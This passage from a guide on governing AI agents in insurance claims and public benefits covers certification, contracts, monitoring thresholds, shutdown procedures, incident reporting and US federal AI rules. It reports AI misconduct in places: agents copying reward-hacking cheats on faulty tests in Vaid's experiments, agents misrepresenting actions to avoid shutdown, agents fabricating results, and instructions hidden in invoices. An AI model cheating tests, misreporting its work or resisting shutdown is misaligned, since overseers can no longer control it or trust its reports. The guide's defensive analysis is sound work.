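| Internal audit | Auditors inside the insurer who had no part in building the agent | Controls, records and individual cases | Only if they run their own cases |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | How the firm manages AI: policies, roles, risk assessments | No |
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm | A supplier's controls on security and, optionally, on privacy and other areas | No, only the controls around the system |
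| AIUC-1 | An accredited auditor and technical testers | A supplier's agent, its security, safety and reliability, and the firm's policies | Yes, for the product as tested |
| Agent Reliability Profile, Level 3 | An independent assessor | One agent as a firm has set it up | Yes, in the firm's own environment |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Hsu and colleagues point out that a certificate shows that an institution has a well-structured management system but does not cover any particular agent. An insurer with the required processes for dealing with risk could be certified even if its agent got one claim in ten wrong. The certificate is still of some use when choosing a supplier, because a firm without such processes is unlikely to notice the errors.

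SOC 2 reports follow criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of a supplier's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. Buyers should read the exceptions the auditor found and the list of controls the supplier expects its customers to run. The customer's controls matter because a hosting firm could get a clean report while its customer gives an agent a credential that can delete everything.

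The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 specifically for agents. It requires a third party to run technical tests at least every quarter, so it comes much closer to examining behaviour. The company also arranges insurance for certified agents. That gives it a reason to want strict tests, since weak ones would lead to losses, but it also earns money from issuing certificates. The certificate covers the supplier's product, not the instructions, connectors and permissions that an insurer adds.

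Hsu and colleagues try to close this gap by assessing a single deployment. Their proposed profile sets out how autonomously an agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. At Level 1 the firm describes these from its own documents, at Level 2 it tests them, and at Level 3 an outside assessor tests them. The overall level is the lowest of the four parts, so an insurer can't claim Level 3 by paying for an independent test of the payment limits while merely asserting that its handlers read what they approve. If the approval log shows that handlers approve by reflex, then under the draft the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. The profile is normally void if the firm adopts a new model that could change tested behaviour, allows a riskier type of action or removes an important control.

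This is the best fit for the small-claims agent, but it is still a proposal, with no results from firms using it. It also doesn't cover fairness, explainability or whether cyber security is adequate, so even a Level 3 profile would need other tests alongside it.

For now, most insurers will depend on internal audit. IBM Promontory wants auditors to learn to audit an agent's chain of thought. This can help them find suspicious cases, but a model's written reasoning may omit a lot. Auditors would learn more by selecting 100 claims themselves, running them through the agent and comparing the payments with the policy terms. They should select the claims without telling the developers.

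### What to put in a supplier's contract

A good test result may no longer hold once a supplier changes the model, so the contract has to support testing. IBM Promontory recommends terms on model updates, compatibility testing and monitoring after an update. DORA already requires EU insurers to secure some audit and exit rights, but they need to negotiate several other details.

- The insurer should get its full logs in a usable format, including tool calls and model versions, for as long as it must keep a claim file. A right to "reasonable assistance" after an incident is much weaker.
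- The supplier should give notice before it changes or withdraws a model, and keep the old version running in the meantime. The stages before wider release take about eleven weeks even if the first three need only one, so 90 days is a sensible period to ask for. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was at least 60 days before it retired a public model. The clause should also cover changes to filters and tools, which can alter results while the model's name stays the same.
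- The contract should bar the supplier from training models on claims data, and state where it stores the data, for how long and which subcontractors can read them.
- The insurer and its regulators need permission to test the service, including with hostile inputs. Without it, an authorised attack may breach the supplier's own terms of use.
- On exit, the supplier should return the logs, instructions and settings, delete its copies and keep the service running until the replacement has passed its tests.

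A small insurer may have to accept a supplier's standard terms, but it can still keep its own logs in the harness and own its test claims. Those 1,000 decided claims are probably its best protection against dependence on one supplier, because it can use them to assess another supplier's model within days.

### What liability insurers cover

Insurers that use AI agents also buy insurance themselves, and the market has begun to limit its cover for AI. Verisk, a firm that drafts many US policy forms, has written optional standard wording that excludes harm arising from generative AI. US insurers have been able to add it to general liability policies since January 2026. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies. Policies without such wording often don't mention AI,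 which leaves the insurer and the policyholder to argue after a loss about whether it is covered.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Both assess the system before insuring it. Snape reports a warning from Lockton that insurers may price autonomous transactions differently, which suggests that buyers should also expect questions about human approval.

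*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that a pass or fail on a benchmark leaves out what an underwriter needs, such as the value exposed, whether a loss would qualify for a payout, the cost of stepping in and the size of the worst losses. The small-claims insurer can supply some of this from its own design, which has a €1,000 cap per claim, a €150,000 hourly limit and a two-hour hold. After the live stage, it will also have a measured error rate.

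However, liability cover wouldn't repay most of the money this agent could lose. If it overpays customers, nobody has a claim against the insurer, so a liability policy doesn't apply. A crime policy may cover theft by an employee or an intruder, but an agent is neither, and the insurer's own system sent the money. Before launch, the insurer should ask for written confirmation of whether any of its policies covers a payment its agent makes because of instructions hidden in an invoice.

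## Monitoring, stopping an agent and handling incidents

An agent that passed every test can start making mistakes after launch, because suppliers update models, fraudsters adapt and customers send kinds of documents that the tests didn't cover. The insurer then has to notice the problem, stop the agent and repay customers who lost money.

### What to measure while the agent works

Six measures cover most of what can go wrong with the small-claims agent, but each can mislead.

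| Measure | What it reveals | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Payments reversed | Wrong payments that somebody caught | It falls when staff stop looking, and it rarely includes underpayments |
| Complaints and appeals | Harm that customers notice | They arrive weeks late, and few people complain about €5 |
| Denied tool calls | Malicious documents or faulty instructions | A renamed tool can cause thousands, while fraud within the agent's permissions causes none |
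| Cost per case | Agents that loop or repeat work | It also falls when an agent skips checks |
| Outcomes by customer group | Faults that affect one group | Small groups vary by chance, and a storm changes the mix of claims |
| Agent's output against the final claim result | Errors that somebody corrected later | Claims that nobody reopened count as correct |

The last measure, which Allianz uses in its dashboards, works best where a person makes the final decision. When an agent pays a claim alone, its output is the final result, so they always match. For those claims, specialists have to reassess a random sample without seeing the agent's answer.

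Fatouros and colleagues also propose tracking how often tools succeed, whether each connector is working, how much work is waiting and how much goes to human review. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with the approved ones before it acts. That check could catch an unauthorised change to the agent's instructions before it affects any payments.

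### Setting an alert threshold

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to set their own alert thresholds, which must start their incident response and automatically notify the right staff.

Suppose specialists recheck 100 random payments a day, and 1% of payments are normally wrong. A fault then raises the error rate to 4%, which affects 60 more customers a day.

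| Errors in the sample that trigger an alert | False alarms in 250 working days | Average days until the alert | Extra customers affected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 66 | 1.1 | 66 |
| 3 or more | 20 | 1.3 | 78 |
| 4 or more | 5 | 1.8 | 105 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 2.7 | 162 |

A threshold of two causes more than one false alarm a week, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. Three is a better choice than five if a false alarm takes half a day's work, because finding such a fault more than a day sooner is worth 19 more false alarms a year. The table assumes that specialists recognise every error. If they recognise only 60% of errors, the average delay with a threshold of three grows to 2.3 days.

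Breaking the figures down, for example by invoice layout, can expose a fault faster. If the agent misreads one layout that makes up 3% of claims, the average payment for that layout may drop sharply on the first day while the overall average barely moves. But an insurer that watches 200 layouts, each with a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, will get two false alarms a day on average. It could have software pause payments only for the layout that triggered the alarm until a person has checked a few claims.

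A single serious failure, as defined for the launch tests, is enough reason to stop the agent immediately. A payment to the wrong person is one example.

### Stopping the agent

Any handler or technician on duty should be able to stop the agent's payments without asking permission. A mistaken stop delays some customers' payments for a few hours, whereas a faulty agent pays out about €100,000 an hour. The head of claims and a compliance officer should both have to agree before the agent's payments restart.

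The payment system should first block everything the agent has requested, including payments in the two-hour hold. If technicians only shut down the harness, the payments already in the queue will still go out, which at 200 claims an hour means about 400 payments worth €200,000. Administrators should then cancel the agent's credentials and remove it from the register of approved agents, so that every system refuses its requests. This works only if the systems check the register on each call. Finally, the administrators should shut down the harness.

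None of this should depend on the agent's cooperation, since the six agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. Given the PocketOS deletion, any other credential the agent could have read should also be revoked.

An agent may have started sub-agents that operators can't easily see. The agencies advise recording each transfer of authority and giving it an expiry time. If every sub-agent's credential depends on its parent's, cancelling the parent's credential stops them all. Staff should then search the log for any calls made after the stop that trace back to the same session.

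After an agent is stopped, staff need to sort out its half-finished claims by hand. The design by Fatouros and colleagues makes this much easier by saving the state of each workflow, including pending approvals, retries and cancellations. If the agent hadn't requested a payment, a handler can start the claim again. If it had requested one but received no reply, someone must check whether the money went out before paying. Staff should also cancel automatic retries. Otherwise the agent could restart and pay a claim that a handler has already settled.

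A full stop would add nearly 1,700 claims a day to the queue, because the usual seven handlers can decide only about 315 a day. A narrower stop is better if the insurer is confident about where the fault lies. If the fault is limited to one invoice layout, handlers can process 60 claims with that layout in eight hours while the agent continues with the rest. The insurer can also return to the previous model version. If everything has to stop, handlers should start with households that have no water or heating. The agent should not prepare the handlers' files, because if it misreads invoices, it will mislead them too.

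DORA requires firms to test their response and recovery plans at least yearly, and after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions. An agent's tools and credentials change more often than that, so it makes more sense to rehearse quarterly and after adding each new tool. At least one rehearsal should start without warning on a weekend. The insurer should record how long it takes for the systems to reject the agent's last request.

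### The incident procedure

1. **Contain.** Block the affected payments and stop as much of the agent as necessary.
2. **Preserve the logs.** Suspend automatic deletion, including at the supplier, and keep copies of the instructions, settings and saved notes.
3. **Find the affected cases.** Search for every claim that the fault could have reached, not just those with complaints.
4. **Reverse.** Cancel payments still on hold, correct the claim files and withdraw wrong letters.
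5. **Notify.** Tell authorities and customers. The deadlines run from early in the incident, so somebody has to start on this during the first step.
6. **Compensate.** Pay customers what they are owed, with interest, without making them apply.
7. **Find the cause.** Establish what failed and why no control caught it.
8. **Decide whether to restart.** Repeat the relevant tests and return the agent to an earlier stage of its release if the cause is uncertain.

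The agencies recommend CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory), which looks for causes in the whole system rather than in one component. If a model misread an invoice, for example, an investigator would ask why the test claims lacked that invoice's layout and who allowed an untested model to go live.

### Which authorities to tell, and when

Three EU laws have separate duties to report incidents. The DORA deadlines are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025).

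| Law | What triggers the duty | Whom to tell, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | A major incident involving information and communication technology (ICT) | The financial supervisor, within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of becoming aware of it; a second report within 72 hours of the first; a final report within a month of the latest update |
| GDPR | A security breach that destroys, loses, alters or exposes personal data | The data protection authority within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely; the people affected without undue delay if the risk is high |
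| AI Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk system, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The provider tells the market surveillance authority within 15 days, or sooner for a death or in the gravest cases; a deployer tells the provider immediately |

Under DORA, a firm must also tell clients without undue delay when a major incident affects their financial interests. If the firm classifies an incident as major only after the first day, it has four hours from that decision to report it. A deadline that falls on a weekend moves to noon on the next working day, but banks can't use this extension for the first two reports. The AI Act duty will in practice start in December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list.

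The GDPR deadline may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) sets out EU governments' position on simplifying these rules. According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the governments want longer deadlines and a review of which breaches firms must report, but no obligation had changed by early November.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines a major incident. The incident must affect critical services. Malicious access that may lead to data loss then makes it major by itself. Otherwise, it must meet at least two thresholds, including:

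- a duration over 24 hours, or more than two hours' downtime in a critical system
- more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 10% of its average daily transactions by number or value
- press coverage or repeated complaints from different clients
- an impact in two or more member states
- costs above €100,000.

Smaller incidents with the same apparent cause count as one major incident if at least two happen within six months and together they meet the test.

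An insurer may not have to report a wrong payment rule under any of the three laws. If a developer releases the faulty formula from the earlier example, which applies the policy limit before the excess, the insurer might underpay 600 customers. DORA defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems, but these systems ran as the developer wrote them. Nobody lost or exposed personal data, so there is probably no GDPR breach to report, although the insurer must still correct inaccurate records. The AI Act duty doesn't apply because handling small property claims isn't a high-risk use. The insurer still owes every underpaid customer the missing money under the policy.

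### A model update that underpays 240 customers

Suppose a supplier's update makes the agent misread one invoice format, taking the subtotal before tax as the total. With German VAT at 19%, a €430 plumber's invoice becomes €361, and the customer receives €261 instead of €330. Customers upload invoices without typing in an amount, so there is no other figure to check the agent's against. The agent doesn't detect the reduction, so it doesn't request approval.

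The format makes up 3% of 2,000 daily claims, and the insurer has set its alert threshold at five errors.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | The update goes live |
| Monday to Thursday | The agent underpays 60 customers a day, 240 in all |
| Thursday, 20:30 | The day's sample contains five errors. The duty manager stops the agent, and compliance suspends log deletion |
| Friday, 08:00 | After an overnight replay, the agent restarts on the old model, and handlers take all invoices in the affected format |
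| Friday, 11:00 | A log query and a rerun produce a list of affected claims |
| Friday, 14:00 | Compliance classifies the incident as major, so the first report is due by 18:00 |
| Friday, 17:00 | The insurer submits the first report |
| Monday, 17:00 | The second report is due. Payments to customers begin |
| One month after the latest update | The final report is due |

With a threshold of five, a fault like this has a one-in-four chance of triggering no alert in the first three days. Lowering the threshold to three reduces that chance to about 1%.

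The query should start from the model version, because other formats might have the same problem:

```sql
SELECT claim_number, invoice_number, total_read, decision, amount_paid
FROM decision_records
WHERE model_version = 'new';
```

The query returns about 8,000 claims. The insurer then runs their invoices through the old model in a test system and lists the claims where the totals differ. Specialists need about 12 hours to check 240 of them at three minutes each. The query includes refusals because an invoice for €110, for example, becomes €92, which is below the €100 excess. The agent would then have proposed a refusal, and a hurried handler might have approved it.

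The insurer must tell the 240 customers and pay them. If their invoices averaged €600, it owes each customer about €96, which comes to about €23,000 in total. It should also inform the supplier, which may have other customers with the same fault. The AI Act duty doesn't apply, and the insurer has no reason to notify the data protection authority unless somebody's data reached the wrong person.

It is less clear whether the insurer must report the incident to the financial supervisor. Claims payment is a supervised service, and the EBA, the EU's banking authority, says that meeting any one part of the "critical services" condition is enough to satisfy it. The fault lasted more than 24 hours. The 240 payments are 12% of the agent's daily average, but the share would be much smaller if the "affected service" includes the insurer's other claims. Repeated complaints would meet another threshold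 in either case.

The answer therefore depends mainly on whether the misreading was an ICT-related incident. The update put false totals into the claims data, which arguably damaged their integrity. Nobody broke into a system, but an incident doesn't need an attacker. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the EU's financial supervisors (the ESAs), counts 3,383 major incidents, mostly caused by system failures and external events. Almost a third began with third parties. An incident can also be major with only 240 customers affected. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, almost 60% of cases affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none.

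I would report the incident, because the first notification is short and the insurer can reclassify the incident later. If the insurer decides not to report it, compliance should write down why.

### When agents copy one another

Firms that run several agents also have to watch for errors that spread from one agent to another. The six agencies describe a hypothetical case in which planning agents keep handing each other unclear tasks until the system is overloaded. Some agents then produce made-up results, which other agents use as if they were correct.

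There is now experimental evidence that rule-breaking spreads too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited using tricks to pass this test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments.

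| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer's decision, nearly always a rejection | 34% |

These figures come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences are convincing because Vaid also showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. In teams with an empty record, and so no example to follow, 33% still cheated in the first round, largely because of one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

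Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% did once the record marked it as accepted. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those that hadn't). When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%.

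In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem in the same experiment cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but in another study cited by Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

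All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Nobody has shown that agents handling insurance claims copy each other in this way. Still, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after finding a way to exchange messages, so the risk isn't confined to planted examples.

For a team of coding agents, the most direct precaution is to mark work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. When a reviewer finds a cheat, the insurer should remove it from the shared record, check the later work of every agent that read it and restart those agents in new sessions. Vaid didn't test whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading, but leaving it there clearly does harm. An agent that checks others' work also shouldn't see whether earlier work was accepted.

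The insurer should combine its measures across all agents that share notes or code. If ten claims agents each handle 200 claims a day and specialists check ten claims from each, one error per agent looks like chance. Combined, those errors would be ten in 100 checked claims, far above the alert threshold. If all ten agents had read the same note, staff would know to check that note first.

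## What government bodies must add

A public body that runs agents needs all the controls an insurer needs, because an agent handling benefit applications can misread a payslip just as an insurer's agent can misread an invoice. Public bodies also have obligations that insurers lack, because usually only one agency pays a given benefit, whereas a household that finds its insurer unfair can buy its next policy elsewhere.

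A public body's power to decide comes from legislation rather than a contract. Before launch, its lawyers have to check whether the law lets software make each decision or reserves it for an official. The log should record the legal provision and the official responsible. When the body refuses an application, it also has to give reasons the applicant can dispute, because applicants can't appeal effectively without them.

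### The US rules for high-impact AI

In the United States, federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). This memorandum, numbered M-25-21, comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum still seems to be in force. No successor had appeared by late 2026, and in August the government's personnel office was still using the high-impact category to classify hiring tools, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

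OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if agencies base certain decisions on it, including who gets a benefit, who stays eligible and who has committed fraud. Having an official sign each decision doesn't change that. An agency can argue that a listed use isn't high-impact, but an official must give the agency's chief AI officer written reasons.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it. If the agency can't inspect a supplier's model, it can send the model queries and study the answers, much as an insurer replays past claims. It must also write an impact assessment that covers:

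- the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data
- the likely effects on privacy and civil rights
- the costs, and when the agency will reassess the system.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, provide suitable human oversight and take public feedback where appropriate. It must also give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate".

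That leaves agencies a lot of discretion. Vought's memorandum doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so an AI agent could refuse a benefit by itself if no other law prevents it. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a refused applicant who never got a human review would have to rely on the appeal rights in other laws.

The computer system needs a security authorisation separate from the risk acceptance, because the two cover different faults. For example, an agent with tightly limited access can still calculate an applicant's income wrongly.

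A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, but the agency must still follow them where practicable and let people opt out when possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary of the reasons.

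The pilot exemption fits the small live group described earlier, but an agency would be unwise to use it to skip testing, because someone wrongly refused a benefit in a pilot loses as much money as someone wrongly refused outside one.

### What agencies did when the deadline came

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on 28 agencies that its journalists contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and withdrew four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department gave no information about appeals for two of its high-impact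 uses.

Other agencies decided that some of their systems were no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot products at one laboratory. The changes may be justified, since an office assistant that drafts emails doesn't decide anybody's rights. But one of the two Copilot products was Copilot Studio, which is for building agents, and one of those agents might screen job applicants. The laboratory therefore needs to classify each agent that its staff build.

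The Small Business Administration had found no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general concluded that the agency needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which uses an app to identify people from photographs, was one of five departments that had neither replied nor published an updated inventory. DHS later published one, but Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.

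An inventory is still useful to outsiders, who could compare NASA's statement with the agency's own entries. But agencies fill in the inventories themselves, and a completed field doesn't show that a safeguard works.

### Officials' estimates of what AI achieves

Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. By May 2026, government-wide deals with AI suppliers had more than 3.4 million users, according to an official cited in Will's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (2026). That figure probably includes many people who only ask a chatbot questions, and it may count people twice if they have accounts on two services.

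The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average, according to Gray Barrett, an official there. That figure is an estimate, and the developers in METR's trial badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. New foreign service officers learn how they should and shouldn't use the department's AI tools.

Officials disagreed about human oversight at an October 2026 conference where Barrett spoke. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Department of Agriculture, said the government no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop and that agents should do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would still give them "minimal privileges, minimal role" and let them run unsupervised only on a well-analysed network with continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at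 US Customs and Border Protection, wanted people to stay involved and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun.

Rojas's conditions make sense for much IT work, where an agent that exceeds its permissions leaves signs on the network. They would do little to protect benefit applicants, because a wrongful refusal looks like normal traffic. An agency that can't afford enough staff to review the refusals its agent drafts should have the agent draft fewer.

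All these figures come from the agencies' own officials, and none measures how often an agent is wrong. To find out, an agency will have to run an agent in shadow mode on its own cases.

### When prompts and logs are public records

An insurer decides how to store its agent's log, within the limits of insurance and privacy law. A US federal agency must also follow the Federal Records Act, which determines what the agency must preserve and when it may destroy records. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains how the law applies to AI.

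Whether AI prompts and outputs are federal records depends on what the agency does with them. They are likely to be records if the agency saves them in its own systems and uses them for official business. If an employee asks a chatbot a few questions for a paper, then changes the topic and never uses the answers, the questions and answers probably aren't records. The same goes for a log that an employee keeps only to refresh their memory. If the security department later copies that log for an investigation, the copy becomes a record.

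The National Archives lists five common uses, all for AI office assistants: research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting notes and revisions. None involves an agent that acts in a business system, but the Archives' criteria for a record are still easy to apply to such an agent's log. A benefits agent's log is very likely a record because it documents official business, the agency relies on it to make decisions, and the agency may need it to defend those decisions.

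An applicant could still end up without evidence if the agency leaves its log on the supplier's platform. Information held there isn't necessarily something the agency has "received", so the agency may have no record to preserve. Because the supplier may also delete the log after 30 days, the agency needs its own copy.

The second concerns "intermediary" records, which an agency uses to create a later record and may destroy once that record exists. Someone might treat the AI agent's log as intermediary and delete it once the decision letter is ready. If the applicant then appealed, the log showing the basis for the decision would be gone. The agency should make the decision record part of the case file from the start.

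An earlier and stricter US Army memo, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), requires system owners to keep all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records. Although this means keeping a lot of trivia from chatbots, it is the better rule for agents that affect people's income, because nobody knows in advance which cases will be appealed.

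In the United States, people can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, which protects some information from release. A single agent log could contain an applicant's payslips, the income level that triggers a fraud check and details of the agency's security. Staff have to black out passages by hand if these are mixed together in one long text. Separate fields let them give the applicant her own evidence and the reasons for the decision without exposing the fraud rules. A journalist who wants to know how often officials reject the agent's drafts needs only totals, which contain no personal data.

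### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

A public body can also lose its supplier for political reasons. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, now called the Department of War. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the department decided that its AI contracts should permit any lawful use. In February Anthropic refused. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

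The dispute affected agencies that have nothing to do with weapons, because President Trump also ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that a judge in March blocked the government from enforcing the measures while the case continued.

Anthropic says the government excluded it for disagreeing with the administration, and that any federal contractor whose views the government dislikes is at risk. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes and rejected the company's restrictions on national security grounds. It also argued that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

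The department relied on two separate legal designations, and each side has won on one of them, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In August a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" in its order. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely.

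Whoever wins, an agency that depends on one model should plan to replace it within 180 days. That is feasible for an agency that already has its own test cases and a contract with a second supplier, since the small-claims agent's tests before wider release take about eleven weeks. An agency that first has to collect test cases and buy a new service could easily run out of time, and would then need enough trained staff to process applications by hand.

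An agency should also read a supplier's usage restrictions before it builds anything, since the supplier may enforce them. Vought recommends contract terms that prevent lock-in and stop suppliers from using government data to improve their commercial products without express permission. Around the start of October 2026, the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, issued its own AI contract clause. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

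### A benefits agent that drafts decisions

Suppose a federal agency pays poorer households a heating allowance of $200 a month and receives 1,000 applications a day. An AI agent reads each applicant's payslips, compares their income with the legal limit and drafts an approval or a refusal. An official then decides. Much of the small-claims procedure also applies here.

| Step | What carries over from small claims | What the agency must add |
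|---|---|---|
| Classify the decision | List each action the agent can take | Treat the agent as high-impact, even though an official decides; list it in the public inventory |
| Limit access | The agent can open only the current case | Security authorisation for the system |
| Set autonomy | A person decides every refusal | A check that the law allows the agent's role; the legal provision in each draft |
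| Test | Replay, hostile inputs, faults, shadow mode | Impact assessment, independent reviewer, signed acceptance of the risk |
| Log | One case number across all systems | A retention schedule approved by the National Archives; separate fields for information that the agency can't release |
| Review | Seeded errors, enough time for each file | Regular training specific to the agent |
| Appeal | A different person decides afresh | The benefit's existing appeal process, extended to cover the agent's part |
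| Correct mistakes | Find and repay everyone affected | Payment for all the months missed |

Government bodies need to take more care with the rule that an agent may pay but not refuse. An insurer that overpays a claim usually bears the loss, but if the heating agency wrongly approves a household and discovers the mistake eight months later, the household may have to repay $1,600. An official should therefore check approvals as well as refusals.

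If 300 of the 1,000 drafts are refusals and each takes eight minutes to review, officials need 40 hours a day to review them. Spending three minutes on each of the 700 approvals takes another 35 hours. If each official can review attentively for six hours a day, the work requires 13 officials. If budget cuts leave only seven, they should keep reviewing every refusal. The agent could then approve clear cases alone, if the law allows it, provided each one is rechecked soon after the first payment, before a large debt builds up.

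Officials will still miss some errors. Suppose the agent wrongly drafts a refusal for 1% of applications, or ten a day, and officials catch 60% of these. Four households a day would then lose an allowance they are entitled to, or 1,000 households over 250 working days. If 12% appeal, the same share as among patients in private Medicare plans, the other 880 get nothing. Together they lose about $2.1 million over a year, or $2,400 each.

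The agency can't rely on appeals to find households it has wrongly refused. If a second official rechecks 20 randomly chosen refusals a day, the agency should find about five wrongful ones in 20 working days. Five are enough to show a problem, and staff can then search the log for similar cases.

The agent can also deny someone money without drafting anything. If it can't read a payslip and leaves the application open, the applicant receives no decision to appeal. Vought counts it as a risk when AI "silently declines to take an action". The agency should send every application that has been idle for, say, ten days to an official, who can phone the applicant.
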